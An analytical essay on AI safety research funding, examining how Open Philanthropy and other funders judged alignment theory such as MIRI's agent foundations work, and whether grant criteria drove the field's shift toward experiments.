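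In the same dataset, work on "foundations and strategy" made up 67% of the events recorded for 2005 to 2013, but only 6% of those for 2024 to 2026. The events are things like the founding of an institute or the publication of an important paper. The first period has only nine events, six of them in this category. The category also includes forecasting and philosophical work on humanity's long-term future, and the compiler searched the recent years far more thoroughly than the early ones. The direction of the change is believable, but the percentages are very weak evidence of what theorists were paid.

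The largest database is Trace, from Manifund, a platform where donors fund projects in public. According to *Announcing Trace*, it covers $2.8 billion of AI safety funding from more than 700 funders, in over 4,500 grants going back to 2003. It draws on tax filings, funders' websites and recipients' announcements. Where a funder publishes no figures, the compilers make a rough estimate and mark it as one.

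Manifund (2026) warns that an AI system assigned most of the subject labels and that some may be wrong. Even correct labels wouldn't distinguish theory from experiments, because they sort grants by cause, such as AI safety or animal welfare, and both kinds of research come under AI safety. Somebody could re-sort the grants by reading thousands of descriptions, but some of the money has no descriptions. Trace credits the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, with $47 million in grants, but it can itemize only 9% of that amount.

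Adding the databases together can also count the same dollar twice, because Open Philanthropy helped finance the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* removes that overlap before calculating its totals. It reports a median AI safety grant of about $257,000 at Open Philanthropy and $25,000 at the LTFF. OpenAI's $30 million would have paid for 1,200 grants of the LTFF's median size, so a funder could have supported many independent theorists without noticeably changing theory's share of funding.

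### How a theory grant gets the wrong label

Classifying grants by title will miss a good deal of theory. Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025) records $1,557,000 for the group that applies singular learning theory to neural networks. The title doesn't mention mathematics, so a reader unfamiliar with Timaeus might put the grant under "Other". Even someone who knew the group's work would have to choose between theory and experiments.

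A search confined to Open Philanthropy's AI focus area, like the one behind the October 2024 count, would also miss grants filed under other headings. Longterm Wiki's *Epistea — AI Safety Conference* describes $326,630 that Open Philanthropy gave in 2025 for ILIAD, a conference on theoretical alignment research. Open Philanthropy filed that grant under capacity building. Its *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists $885,000 for "AI Safety Research" at the University of Texas at Austin under the general heading of global catastrophic risks.

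Classifying grants by recipient instead can overstate how much money went to theory. SFF gave $325,000 in 2023 to the Alignment Research Center, one of the main theory groups, for its team that tested AI models. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $150,000 for a project to retrain people for work on AI safety. A recipient's label can also go out of date. MIRI spent $6.5 million in 2024, about as much as in 2021, but by then it had given priority to policy and communications. A database that labeled all of MIRI's work as agent foundations would show almost no decline in spending on that research.

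The record of a general support grant doesn't show how the organization divided the money. Open Philanthropy's 2019 award to MIRI paid for alignment research, internships, a summer fellowship and workshops for computer scientists, without setting an amount for any of them. Even MIRI's payroll might not have shown which salaries to count as theory, because part of the research was secret and the research staff included engineers.

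These choices matter even for a short list of grants, such as the one Open Philanthropy published around early 2025. It has 25 awards worth $29.6 million in total, and most of the money went to policy, forecasting and training. The clearest case of theory is $1.65 million over three years for research led by Scott Aaronson on AI safety and computational complexity, the study of how hard problems are for computers (amount from Longterm Wiki's *The University of Texas at Austin — Research on AI Safety*). Eleven of the 25 awards, worth $6.4 million, paid for technical research or tests of AI models. The table shows theory's share of the list under four sets of choices.

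| Grants in the total | Only Aaronson's project is theory | Timaeus is theory too |
|---|---|---|
| All 25 | 6% | 11% |
| The 11 technical ones | 26% | 50% |

The list is far too short to represent the year. It happens to include two large awards for theoretical or partly theoretical work and none to a group like Redwood Research. But the range from 6% to 50% comes entirely from two choices that a careful analyst could make either way. The $885,000 for unspecified research in Texas would widen the range further.

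### Theory's share

The best available comparison of theory's share of funding is between 2017 and 2025 at Open Philanthropy. MIRI received 9% of the 2017 total, or 28% excluding OpenAI. The technical team expected to grant $140 million in 2025, so theorists would have needed about $13 million to match the first share and $39 million to match the second. The awards to Aaronson, Timaeus and the ILIAD conference total $3.5 million, or 2.5% of the $140 million, although the conference money came from a different budget.

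That is certainly an undercount. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving credits a colleague with funding dozens of projects in theory and interpretability, and many of those awards would not be on a list from the first few months of the year. If enough of them were theoretical, and if all funding for groups like Timaeus counted as theory, the total for theory might have reached $13 million. A total of $39 million seems much less likely, because it is 11 times the amount identified here.

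Theory's share of this funder's technical grants probably fell, but the databases don't show by how much. Someone who counts the OpenAI grant as alignment funding and defines theory broadly could still argue that the share hardly changed. For a large part of the remaining money, theory's share can't be calculated because SFF gives nearly everything as general support.

### Theory's level

The amount of money going to theory rose from 2017 to 2020, when MIRI's spending more than tripled and Open Philanthropy's support for MIRI grew even faster. It probably dipped over the next few years, though the dip may have been small. MIRI spent $2.4 million less in 2022 than in 2020, but new money made up for some of that. In 2022, for instance, the FTX Future Fund gave Lionel Levine of Cornell $1.5 million for research it labelled alignment theory, about 5% of the estimated $32 million the fund gave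 to AI safety before it collapsed. The Alignment Research Center was also growing in this period, but its general support is hard to divide between theory and testing models.

Funding for theory was probably rising again by 2025, since Open Philanthropy was paying for new theoretical work and the British programme had begun. The largest increase came after the period in which theory is supposed to have declined. In 2026, Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* set out plans for small and medium-sized experiments and "semiautomated alignment theory", in which AI systems help researchers with the reasoning. The grant is Coefficient Giving's largest ever for AI safety, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026). Resolution was formerly called Sequent and has merged with Timaeus.

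Of the $160 million, $108 million is guaranteed, and the rest depends on how many people Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. The announcement doesn't divide the money between theory and experiments, so anyone entering it in a database would have to give the whole sum one label or guess at a split. If theory receives only a tenth of the guaranteed money, it will still get $10.8 million, more than any of Open Philanthropy's three large grants to MIRI. That would be only about 1% of the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expected to commit to technical safety, security and field-building in 2026.

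## What funders asked for and how they judged theory

The grant databases show who received money but not why, though Open Philanthropy often gave its reasons elsewhere. Between 2016 and 2025 it explained four grants to MIRI, released reviews of three MIRI papers and issued two broad calls for research on AI alignment and safety. Most of its criteria concerned measurable results, relevance to the kind of AI it expected, or its own ability to judge the work. These documents therefore give some idea of which criteria counted against theory.

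### The review of 2016

In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more researchers. MIRI's work often fell outside any academic subfield, so Open Philanthropy had trouble finding people who could assess it. It asked MIRI for five noteworthy recent papers or results, and MIRI sent five on agent foundations. Four were about what odds to give a mathematical statement that would take too long to check, and the fifth was about how a system can reason about its own reasoning.

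Four technical advisers studied the written work: Christiano, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, and Dario Amodei and Christopher Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also reviewed it. Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research and its bearing on safety. MIRI asked for the fifth result, on logical induction, to be kept secret, so only Dewey and Christiano assessed it.

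Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes the questions given to reviewers. The academics were asked whether a paper's argument was sound, what it added to existing knowledge and how hard it would be for someone else to get the same result. The advisers were asked whether the paper dealt with a real obstacle to safe AI and how it might matter for future machine learning systems. A proof could do well on all these questions without an experiment or a benchmark.

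*Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, did best. Its motivating example is a program that installs a new version of itself only after proving that the new version is safe. The program has to rely on proofs from a system much like its own, and Gödel showed that a consistent logic this powerful cannot prove its own consistency. Fallenstein and Kumar get around this by assuming that certain very large infinite sets exist. If a statement has a proof that relies on n such sets, their system can accept the statement by assuming that n + 1 exist. A program that starts with ten can therefore approve a chain of roughly ten successors, each with one set fewer than the last.

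The outside reviewer guessed that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, and recommended a follow-up on real software. One adviser found the paper about as promising as other safety research they had seen. Another thought it was the most impressive MIRI work they knew, but felt "really unexcited about this as safety research" because they expected AI systems to rely mainly on rules of thumb instead of proofs. Since this adviser admired the result, relevance was their only criterion for rejecting the research.

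Most of the other papers impressed reviewers less. The advisers compared the work as a whole to what an intelligent graduate student might produce unsupervised in one to three years. They also agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to advanced AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy decided against the larger grant because it judged the progress limited and the relevance low, though it called its view of the relevance particularly tentative.

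Neither finding depended on a requirement for measurable results. The funder asked 12 people to read MIRI's proofs. If it had simply wanted experiments or benchmarks, it could have turned MIRI down without that review.

### MIRI's forecast and reply

Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, asked MIRI beforehand how it expected the reviews to turn out. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares, 2016) includes the forecasts Soares had sent. The table shows the chance he gave of each verdict from the outside reviewers.

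| Paper | Bad | Middling | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% | 57% | 8% |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 25% | 65% | 10% |

He was too pessimistic about the last paper but roughly right about the first two. One reviewer of *Asymptotic Convergence* found gaps in the proof, which MIRI then clarified. Another thought the paper added very little to existing knowledge.

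Soares mostly accepted the second criticism. He thought neither of the first two papers was compelling on its own, and that they were interesting because of how they fitted together. *Inductive Coherence* gives a way to respect logical relations, so that the probabilities of two claims that can't both be true never add up to more than 100%. *Asymptotic Convergence* gives a way to learn from patterns, so that someone who has seen many digits of pi thinks a distant digit is as likely to be a 5 as a 3. The simplest methods for these two tasks were incompatible, and attempts to combine their advantages led to logical induction.

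Soares later said that the proof in *Asymptotic Convergence* took MIRI less than a week to finish, and that the impressive step was noticing the problem. A reviewer who asks how hard it would be to derive the result could easily miss that contribution. Before the review, Yudkowsky had said he expected the ideas that would eventually make AI safe to have very simple cores, so a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem would think, "Oh I could have thought of that."

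If they were right, Open Philanthropy's method was biased against conceptual work even though it demanded no experiments. But someone could defend a weak paper in the same way. A sceptic on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that Dewey had once worked with MIRI and had spent 100 hours considering its research. If he still wasn't persuaded, the sceptic argued, the cause was more likely to be poor research than poor communication. Soares accepted some of the blame for poor communication. He had let the discussion focus on which specific failure each line of research would prevent, although he didn't think that was a good way to choose research problems.

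One adviser cited an experimental success as a model of good research. Researchers had found a way to correct a popular learning algorithm's tendency to overestimate how well it would do, and the correction also improved modern systems. The example is both relevant to neural networks and easy to check, so it doesn't show which quality the adviser valued more.

Soares thought he and the advisers disagreed mainly about AI itself. Compared with them, he thought it would be much harder to make very capable AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and that basic research was more likely to change which kind of advanced AI came first. Both points bear on whether the research was relevant. Neural networks have since produced the most capable systems, which supports the advisers on the second point but doesn't settle the first.

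### Why MIRI still received $500,000

Open Philanthropy thought one could argue for giving MIRI anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It chose $500,000 to show that it saw substantial value in MIRI but did not fully endorse it.

Open Philanthropy's doubts about its own judgement were a reason to fund part of MIRI's work. Few people were clearly qualified to assess the research, MIRI had worked on AI risk for years when hardly anyone else did, and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these subjects longest, tended to be the most optimistic about it. Open Philanthropy also expected agent foundations to attract less money from traditional sources than other research it might support, so a grant could do a lot of good if the work turned out to be better than it looked.

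Several of Open Philanthropy's other reasons for the grant had little to do with agent foundations. It wanted more people and a wider range of approaches in the field. It also credited MIRI with explaining the alignment problem early, and hoped for better results from the new machine learning agenda. Part of the money was meant to thank MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review.

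Open Philanthropy expected to renew the grant after a year. After two years, it would probably want to see a "stronger and easier-to-evaluate case" for the relevance of agent foundations, impressive results from the machine learning agenda, or some other new benefit. This is the closest it came to requiring measurability in its early dealings with MIRI. However, it wanted the argument for the research to be easier to evaluate, and that argument did not have to include experiments.

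Open Philanthropy also worried that MIRI had very little hands-on experience with machine learning, because it had an intuition that safety research would probably work best in close contact with the latest systems. This preference would have counted against most theorists, even if they met every deadline.

### Dewey's odds

In 2017 Dewey gave his own view of what MIRI called highly reliable agent design, the part of agent foundations that tries to describe ideal reasoning and decision-making completely and from first principles. He accepted much of MIRI's argument. He agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory, that some mistakes in designing advanced AI could be catastrophic, and that people should worry if they had no description of what such a system was doing.

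He doubted that MIRI's research would supply the description. His best comparison was AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that no computer could run. He knew of no one who had used such a theory to predict, explain or fix a fault in a real AI system. He also thought more AI researchers would have taken up the research by then if it were very promising.

Because of these two doubts, he saw about a 20% chance that a mature version of the research would significantly help people build aligned AI if they had done little other alignment work. He lowered his estimate to about 10% after accounting for other work. He thought it was more promising to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, an idea he took mainly from Christiano, and that this would leave less for MIRI's theory to add.

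Dewey's objections were mostly about relevance. He said he would become more confident that the approach could work if somebody used a complete theory of ideal reasoning to solve a problem in an existing system. He wanted to see a connection with real AI. A theorist could call this a demand for measurable results, but measurable results on a benchmark for idealized agents would not have provided that connection.

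He relied on the opinion of AI researchers because the work was difficult for him to judge himself. He knew that such opinion could mislead. For example, he believed MIRI's work on decision theory was a very significant advance in philosophy, even though it had won few supporters among professional philosophers, which he attributed to social and communication problems. He did not think the same problems explained the AI researchers' reaction, partly because their reviews had been careful and he had talked at length with the advisers.

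He expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants at the time to come from increasing the number of people who understood both machine learning and the risks of advanced AI. Agent foundations appealed to few machine learning researchers, so he had another reason to favour other research. A funder with this aim would fund topics that interested the people it hoped to attract, even if it thought theory and experiments equally useful.

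Even so, a 10% chance was enough to make Dewey keen to support some of the research, since other funders would probably neglect it. He thought MIRI was already about the right size to find out whether the work was better than it looked, and he was ambivalent about funding further growth.

### The larger grants

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy raised its support for MIRI anyway, from $500,000 for one year to $1.25 million a year for three years. One sceptic had bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI's research would be no more favourable than the last, and the money went to MIRI when he lost.

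Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons. First, it had by then made several more grants in AI safety, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement. Second, an outside expert in machine learning had reviewed logical induction very positively. The expert was interested in AI safety and was regarded as outstanding by at least one close adviser and by the field generally. Until then, Open Philanthropy had found nobody with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's technical work.

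The 2017 decision is the best evidence that difficulty in judging theory had limited funding. After a trusted specialist vouched for one result, Open Philanthropy saw a much stronger case that MIRI's research had some chance of being extremely valuable. Its advisers' views still left it sceptical that the research was valuable, and MIRI hadn't switched to experiments or agreed to milestones. The decision also partly supports plex's complaint about legible signals, because Open Philanthropy chose to describe the expert by their standing. A less famous mathematician with the same opinion would probably have carried less weight. However, Open Philanthropy said it would not normally make such a grant on the strength of one review, and that its respect for MIRI's thinking and record also counted.

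Open Philanthropy decided the next two grants differently. Its *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* explains that a small group of staff and outside advisers read material from several organizations, discussed it, and then voted on how to divide a fixed budget, with each grant set at the average of their votes. A single sceptic could therefore reduce a grant but not block it. If nine members of a committee of ten voted to give an organization $1 million and the tenth voted to give it nothing, the organization would still receive $900,000.

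The committee set the 2019 award, about $2.65 million over two years. Open Philanthropy wrote that its view of the basic arguments for and against supporting MIRI had changed little, and repeated this when it awarded $7.7 million in 2020. About $1.46 million of the 2020 grant came through a partnership with Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. MIRI (2020) called the grant its largest to date and expected Open Philanthropy to cover roughly 60% of its budget for 2020 and 2021.

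Open Philanthropy was willing to fund people it knew, even though it still had reservations about the relevance of MIRI's work and MIRI was by then keeping most of its new results secret.

### The call of 2021

Strangers faced different rules. In 2021 Open Philanthropy published an open call for alignment projects "working with deep learning systems". Academics, company researchers and independent researchers could all apply, for up to $1 million over no more than two years. The research had to fit one of four directions:

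- measuring and forecasting risks;
- using human feedback on tasks that people find hard to evaluate;
- understanding the inside of neural networks;
- making AI systems truthful and honest.

The restriction to deep learning is a relevance criterion. Open Philanthropy said it was focusing on scenarios in which developers build advanced AI from large neural networks. But its concerns were much like those of theorists, and included a version of the treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well only until its developers release it. An expert on agent foundations could have shared all these concerns and still had no project that qualified.

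The call allowed some theory about neural networks. Applicants in the fourth direction could propose to develop "definitions and concepts" useful for machine learning research. But most of the example projects involved building, testing or examining models.

Open Philanthropy required applicants to outline their planned steps, including any experiments, and say what they would learn if the project went well. It wanted most of the two- to five-page description to cover those points, and the rest to explain how the result would reduce the risks it cared about. Grantees had to send a three-page progress report every six months and a final report.

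These rules amount to a mild requirement that projects be measurable. Open Philanthropy accepted that many details would be uncertain until the work began, and it set no target that a project had to reach. A mathematician with a definite question about neural networks could have written a decent application, but it would have been much harder for someone like Wentworth's Alice, who first has to work out what the question is.

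The renewal terms were stricter. Open Philanthropy would not renew these grants, but it might invite people who had done outstanding work to apply for larger and longer ones. This resembles the selection Wentworth describes, because a researcher with nothing to show after two years would be unlikely to be invited. But it doesn't prove that Open Philanthropy judged "outstanding" by the number of papers.

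Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) reports $14.5 million in awards and names 24 recipients. Nineteen were at universities or similar institutions, including David Bau of Northeastern, Samuel Bowman of New York University, Chelsea Finn of Stanford and David Blei of Columbia. One worked at the Allen Institute for AI, and the list gives no institution for the other four. Bau later received another $562,128 to study the inner workings of large language models.

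The list names people and research directions but doesn't describe the projects, and a few may have involved a lot of mathematics. Still, a call limited to work with deep learning was likely to produce mostly experiments. The number of professors fits plex's point about credentials, but it also fits Dewey's hope of bringing more machine learning researchers into the field.

### The call of 2025

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) was larger and had more room for theory. Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million in five months on 21 research areas. It starred its eight favourites and marked three areas with a dagger to show that it would set a high bar for proposals in them. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025) gives the reasons and conditions for each area. The table shows the areas most open to theorists and the one experimental area with a dagger.

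| Area | Status | What applicants had to show, or would ideally show |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating rare misbehaviour from a model's internals | Starred | Ideally, tests in cases where sampling gives the right answer |
| Theory of inductive biases | Unmarked | Evidence that real networks don't commonly violate the theory |
| Conceptual clarity about AI risk | High bar | Deep knowledge of earlier work; for research on agency, a strong record and ideally a link to experiments |
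| New approaches to aligning superintelligence | High bar | A strong record, and some chance of feedback from the real world |
| More transparent designs for AI models | High bar | A working language model, and a test of whether it is easier to understand |

The starred area in this table was a favourite specifically for researchers with a strong background in theory. The aim is to calculate the probability of a rare failure from a model's internal workings. If a model does something disastrous once in a billion uses, a developer who tries it a million times has only about a 0.1% chance of seeing the problem. Researchers can test a method on events common enough to count, then apply it to events that are too rare. This is very close to the Alignment Research Center's target of matching or beating sampling, and would meet both a relevance criterion and a measurability requirement.

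Inductive biases are the tendencies that lead a network to learn one solution when many would fit its training data. A theory of them might show, for example, how likely a network is to develop hidden goals. The theorist in the first section, who studies how neural networks learn but can't promise milestones, does this kind of work. Open Philanthropy wanted such proposals, but it did not star the area, and it required researchers to make sure that real networks don't commonly violate their claims. It also preferred regular tests, first on toy models and then on language models as soon as possible.

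In the same guide, Open Philanthropy said that people should, wherever possible, answer questions about current language models by "running thorough experiments" rather than by "doing math or theorizing". But it accepted that experiments alone could not settle some questions, such as what a model would do on every possible input. It expected theory to become more necessary as AI improved, because researchers would have more possibilities to search and might have less reason to trust a system's answers.

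In its main call, Open Philanthropy said it was far from confident that any existing technique would keep working on AI much more capable than people, and it wanted basic research towards "a more principled theory" of how AI systems behave. It compared AI with nuclear power plants and rockets, which people trust because engineers have sound theories of how they work. Open Philanthropy therefore had a reason to fund theory, even though it preferred experiments when they could answer the question.

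The daggers marked the kinds of theory furthest from experiments. Research on the nature of agency, the core of agent foundations, came under conceptual clarity. Open Philanthropy considered that area promising in the abstract, but thought it had always been more intellectually appealing than tractable. It also warned that it "may lack the expertise to distinguish useful proposals from off-target proposals". Yet it cited critical writing by Wentworth and Soares as related work, and mentioned Benson-Tilsen's work on agency.

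Open Philanthropy gave nearly the same explanation for the dagger on more transparent designs. Applicants in that area had to end up with a language model at least as capable as Pythia-70m, a small public model, and test whether people could understand it better than existing models. Few kinds of safety research are easier to measure, so a measurability requirement can't explain the area's high bar. The bar can instead be explained by doubts about tractability and a shortage of expertise, both of which Open Philanthropy gave as reasons for all three daggers.

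The call was hardest for newcomers to theory to enter. Open Philanthropy encouraged people to apply even if they had barely thought about the call's topics, so a young programmer with no history in the field could propose an experiment on language models. But it wanted a strong record from anyone proposing research on agency or a new approach to superintelligence, which a young philosopher would have struggled to show. It partly made up for this by offering planning grants of three or six months for new approaches to superintelligence, so that applicants could develop a full proposal, consult advisers and find partners.

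The call also had a general relevance criterion, which required a project to study large language models or be likely to yield insights that would carry over to them. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and was not a ranking of the most important research. Such a bias can persist because staff who know experimental work will list experimental topics, and successful applicants on those topics may become the next advisers. It can also change quickly when a funder hires someone who knows theory.

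The favourites also left out work other than theory. One researcher who welcomed the call wrote on LessWrong that it contained surprisingly little about how to make an AI system do what its developers intend, as opposed to testing or studying one. The missing work was mostly experimental, such as training models through debate. The researcher acknowledged that much of it needed expensive models, suited AI companies better than universities, and would produce fewer papers for the money.

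### What the main donor ruled out

Open Philanthropy also had to consider what its main donor, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation Good Ventures, would pay for. In 2024 Good Ventures withdrew from a handful of causes that made up less than 5% of its annual giving. Open Philanthropy said it would set a higher bar for grants that could take up much of the foundation's limited time and attention.

Moskovitz said that his energy and political influence were limited, as was his money, and that he wanted to use them on causes he felt more sure about. He also disliked some of the rationalist community's discussion norms, which he thought made room for fringe opinions. None of these reasons concerns whether outsiders can measure a project's results.

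The announcement didn't list all the causes, but people who discussed it mentioned the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates, and the moral standing of digital minds. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organization behind LessWrong, argued that the decision would drive away people interested in unusual ideas. He named MIRI and decision theory among the things that had helped attract other donors. But he hadn't seen a full list, and he didn't say that alignment theory was on it. By October 2025 Good Ventures was again open to funding work on digital minds.

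There is little sign that Good Ventures' restrictions excluded theoretical alignment research. Good Ventures paid for Timaeus in 2025, and Open Philanthropy supported Aaronson's research and the ILIAD conference around the same time. Moskovitz's later gift of $10 million to MIRI also makes a ban on that organization unlikely. The restrictions may still have hurt some theorists indirectly, by cutting money for places and projects that the rationalist community relied on. A grantmaker might also have hesitated to recommend an odd proposal from that community if she thought it would exhaust the donor's patience.

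### Written rules and inferred ones

Open Philanthropy judged theory most consistently by its relevance. It refused MIRI a larger grant in 2016 partly because of doubts about relevance, limited its 2021 call to deep learning on the same grounds, and applied the criterion again in 2025 through its rule about language models. It also openly said that it found theory hard to judge. That difficulty helped MIRI get a small grant in 2016 and counted against newcomers in 2025.

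The evidence for a measurability requirement is weaker and comes later. Open Philanthropy asked for planned steps and regular reports in 2021, and in 2025 it wanted theorists to check their claims against real networks. The 2025 condition also concerns relevance, because a theory that doesn't hold for real networks can't help predict their behavior. The strongest evidence against a general requirement is the 2020 grant to MIRI, the largest of the four, which Open Philanthropy made while MIRI kept most of its new research secret.

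Critics also infer that grantmakers turned down good theorists for lacking measurable results. These documents can't rule that out, since they deal almost entirely with grants that Open Philanthropy made or invited. They do suggest that such a rule would have hurt unknown theorists most. MIRI had years of conversations with Open Philanthropy's staff and could explain its research over many hours. In 2021, an unknown theorist had five pages. In 2025, applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, which leaves very little space to defend an idea that isn't yet clear.

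## Whether grants moved before or after the research did

If grant criteria started the move to experiments, funders must have changed their criteria before researchers changed their work. But that order alone doesn't show that the criteria caused the move. Open Philanthropy's 2021 call, for example, invited research on human feedback. In 2022 researchers posted 43 papers on that and related methods to arXiv, a site for papers that have not yet gone through peer review, and in 2025 they posted 1,777. The call's 24 named grantees were spread over four subjects and can't have written more than a small part of those papers. A much better explanation for the growth is that AI companies had made human feedback a standard part of training chatbots.

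Papers also appear months or years after the work in them began, so a count of papers makes research seem to change later than it did. If papers on a subject multiply before the grants arrive, the research almost certainly moved first. When the increase comes a year after a grant, the researchers may still have chosen the subject before they applied, or they may have heard what the funder wanted before it published a call.

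### What researchers published

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Researching Alignment Research*, made the first large automated map of the field's writing. A language model converted each title and abstract into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers, and an algorithm used these to sort the articles into five groups. After skimming the articles, the team named the groups foundations, agents, tools (such as language models), governance, and human values.

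*A descriptive not prescriptive overview of current AI*, a shorter account by the same team, places most of the field's seminal work in the foundations group. A few prolific people wrote much of that group's output, mostly on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers. Their work had little connection with the applied work on agents and tools. This supports the usual story that theory came first, but the map ends in 2022, before ChatGPT, so it misses most of the period in which experiments multiplied.

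Kirchner and colleagues warned that counting articles favours questions that are easy to write about, and may entirely miss subjects that researchers consider dangerous to publish on. MIRI kept most of its new results secret from 2018, while its spending was rising towards its peak. Publication counts therefore understate how much theory MIRI was funding in those years.

The team also found that alignment papers on arXiv had apparently declined in recent years. They suspected that their method was the cause, because they had started from a bibliography compiled in early 2020. When they trained a program to recognize alignment papers and ran it on arXiv's AI section, they found a rapid rise instead. With the uncorrected count, research would have appeared to shrink just as Open Philanthropy's technical grants approached their peak.

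Two counts from 2026 cover the later years. The LessWrong dataset that lists $763.6 million in grants also tracks arXiv papers by keyword. A separate project, described on the Effective Altruism Forum, had a language model read the titles and abstracts of 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences. The model classed 2,328 of them as AI safety.

| Year | Interpretability papers on arXiv | All safety papers on arXiv | Safety papers at three conferences |
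|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | | | 9 |
| 2020 | 34 | | 26 |
| 2021 | 69 | 351 | 31 |
| 2022 | 81 | 427 | 48 |
| 2023 | 125 | 890 | 101 |
| 2024 | 257 | 2,191 | 370 |
| 2025 | 657 | 3,813 | 744 |

How fast the field appears to have grown depends on what counts as safety research. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* uses a very broad definition. It estimates that about 45,000 safety-related articles appeared between 2018 and 2023 and that yearly output roughly quadrupled. The conference papers increased elevenfold, from only nine in 2019, by 2023.

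Papers in all these counts are sorted by subject rather than method, so the counts show when largely experimental subjects grew but not when theory shrank. The conference project found 27 papers on agent foundations across all years, against 657 on interpretability. The ratio exaggerates the gap, because agent foundations theorists mostly post on the Alignment Forum. The arXiv search found hardly any agent foundations papers from before 2024, which its compiler attributes to the name being newer than the research.

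On the LessWrong compiler's list of events, foundations and strategy fell from 67% to 6%, while technical safety rose to about 60%. The compiler warns that the list reflects how much one person collected, not how much happened. The list suggests that foundations work lost share first to other subjects and only later to experiments. Broad thinking about global risks was still the largest subject in 2013–2016, with ten of 27 events. The next three years had ten events in field-building and four in governance, and interpretability and AI control didn't appear as separate subjects until 2020 and 2021.

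### Six comparisons

The table sets changes in research beside the grants or calls most likely to have influenced them.

| Subject | Change in research | Change in funding | Which moved first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback at OpenAI | First experiments in 2017 | $30 million grant in March 2017 | Too close to tell |
| Alignment research at MIRI | Cutbacks from late 2020 | Largest Open Philanthropy grant in 2020, deep learning call in 2021 | Research |
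| Interpretability | Papers double from 2020 to 2021 | Call in 2021, awards reported in 2022 | Research, probably |
| AI control | Research plan by 2023 | Grants to Redwood Research from 2021 | Grants |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | Specialist groups from 2022 | Most of the money in 2024 and 2025 | Research, probably |
| Safety papers at conferences | Fastest growth in 2024 | Open Philanthropy's technical grants peak in 2021 or 2022 | Grants, but the connection is doubtful |

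MIRI's case is the clearest because MIRI said when it made its decisions. It lost hope in its main programme in 2020, while Open Philanthropy was still increasing its support. The call for deep learning proposals came afterwards. MIRI's timeline is not evidence of when independent theorists made their decisions.

Interpretability research also began growing before the call that named it. Christopher Olah and his colleagues began *Circuits*, an influential series of articles on the parts inside neural networks, in March 2020. The number of papers doubled by 2021, too soon for researchers funded through the call to have caused it, but the increase was only 35 papers. Growth slowed to 17% in 2022 and then accelerated each year, reaching 156% in 2025, so nearly all the expansion came after the call. Grants may have helped expand the subject without having started it.

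AI control is the best example of funding coming before the research. Open Philanthropy gave Redwood Research $9.4 million in 2021, the year of its founding, and Redwood had a formal research plan for control by 2023. Redwood's staff developed the subject after the grant, so Open Philanthropy can't have selected them for following that plan. Its choice of people mattered more than any criterion about control.

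Large funders seem to have begun paying for tests of dangerous abilities after the research was under way. The team that became METR started in 2022, and Apollo Research, another testing group, in 2023. The LessWrong dataset lists no grants for such tests before 2024, but it misses at least one, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the Alignment Research Center's testing team in 2023. Still, nearly all the $96.7 million in the dataset dates from 2024 and 2025. Much of it came from governments, which had their own reasons to worry about what new models could do.

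The conference papers are harder to interpret. Their number rose from 48 in 2022 to 370 in 2024, while Open Philanthropy's technical grants were falling from their peak. Grants could still have driven the increase if research normally takes two years to reach print.

The papers' acknowledgments make that reply less convincing. The conference project searched the text of about 2,300 safety papers for links to known safety organizations, training programmes and funders. About 600 had a link, and only 120, or 5% of all the papers searched, credited Open Philanthropy. Five of the nine papers from 2019 had a link, compared with only 150 of the 954 searchable papers from 2026. The search missed some acknowledgments, and grantees may have inspired people who never received a grant. Even so, most of the growth came from researchers who probably had no alignment grant.

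Like the companies' post-training teams, most of these newcomers had probably never been alignment theorists, so they made experiments a larger part of the literature without anyone giving up theory. Grants could explain more of the change among people with links to the safety organizations, whose papers increased from five to 150. But the counts and dates don't show how many of them would have chosen the same subjects without grants.

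### How criteria can pass on a change

Grant criteria can also be an intermediate cause, which statisticians call a mediator. Suppose language models improve, and funders come to expect that developers will build advanced AI from neural networks. The funders rewrite their calls for proposals to request research on such networks, and researchers who need the money change their plans. The new criteria then move people into experiments, but the improvement in language models started the shift.

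In an invented example, 40 of 100 theorists would switch to experiments as soon as good language models existed, whatever funders wanted. Another 20 would switch only if funders rewrote their calls for proposals, which funders would do only because of the models. All 60 switch, and none would have done so without the models, so the models caused the whole shift. If the models had existed but the calls had stayed the same, 40 would still have switched, so the new criteria caused a third of the shift. A critic of funders and someone who credits technology could therefore both be right, and a funder that wanted more theory could have kept those 20 people working on it by leaving its calls alone.

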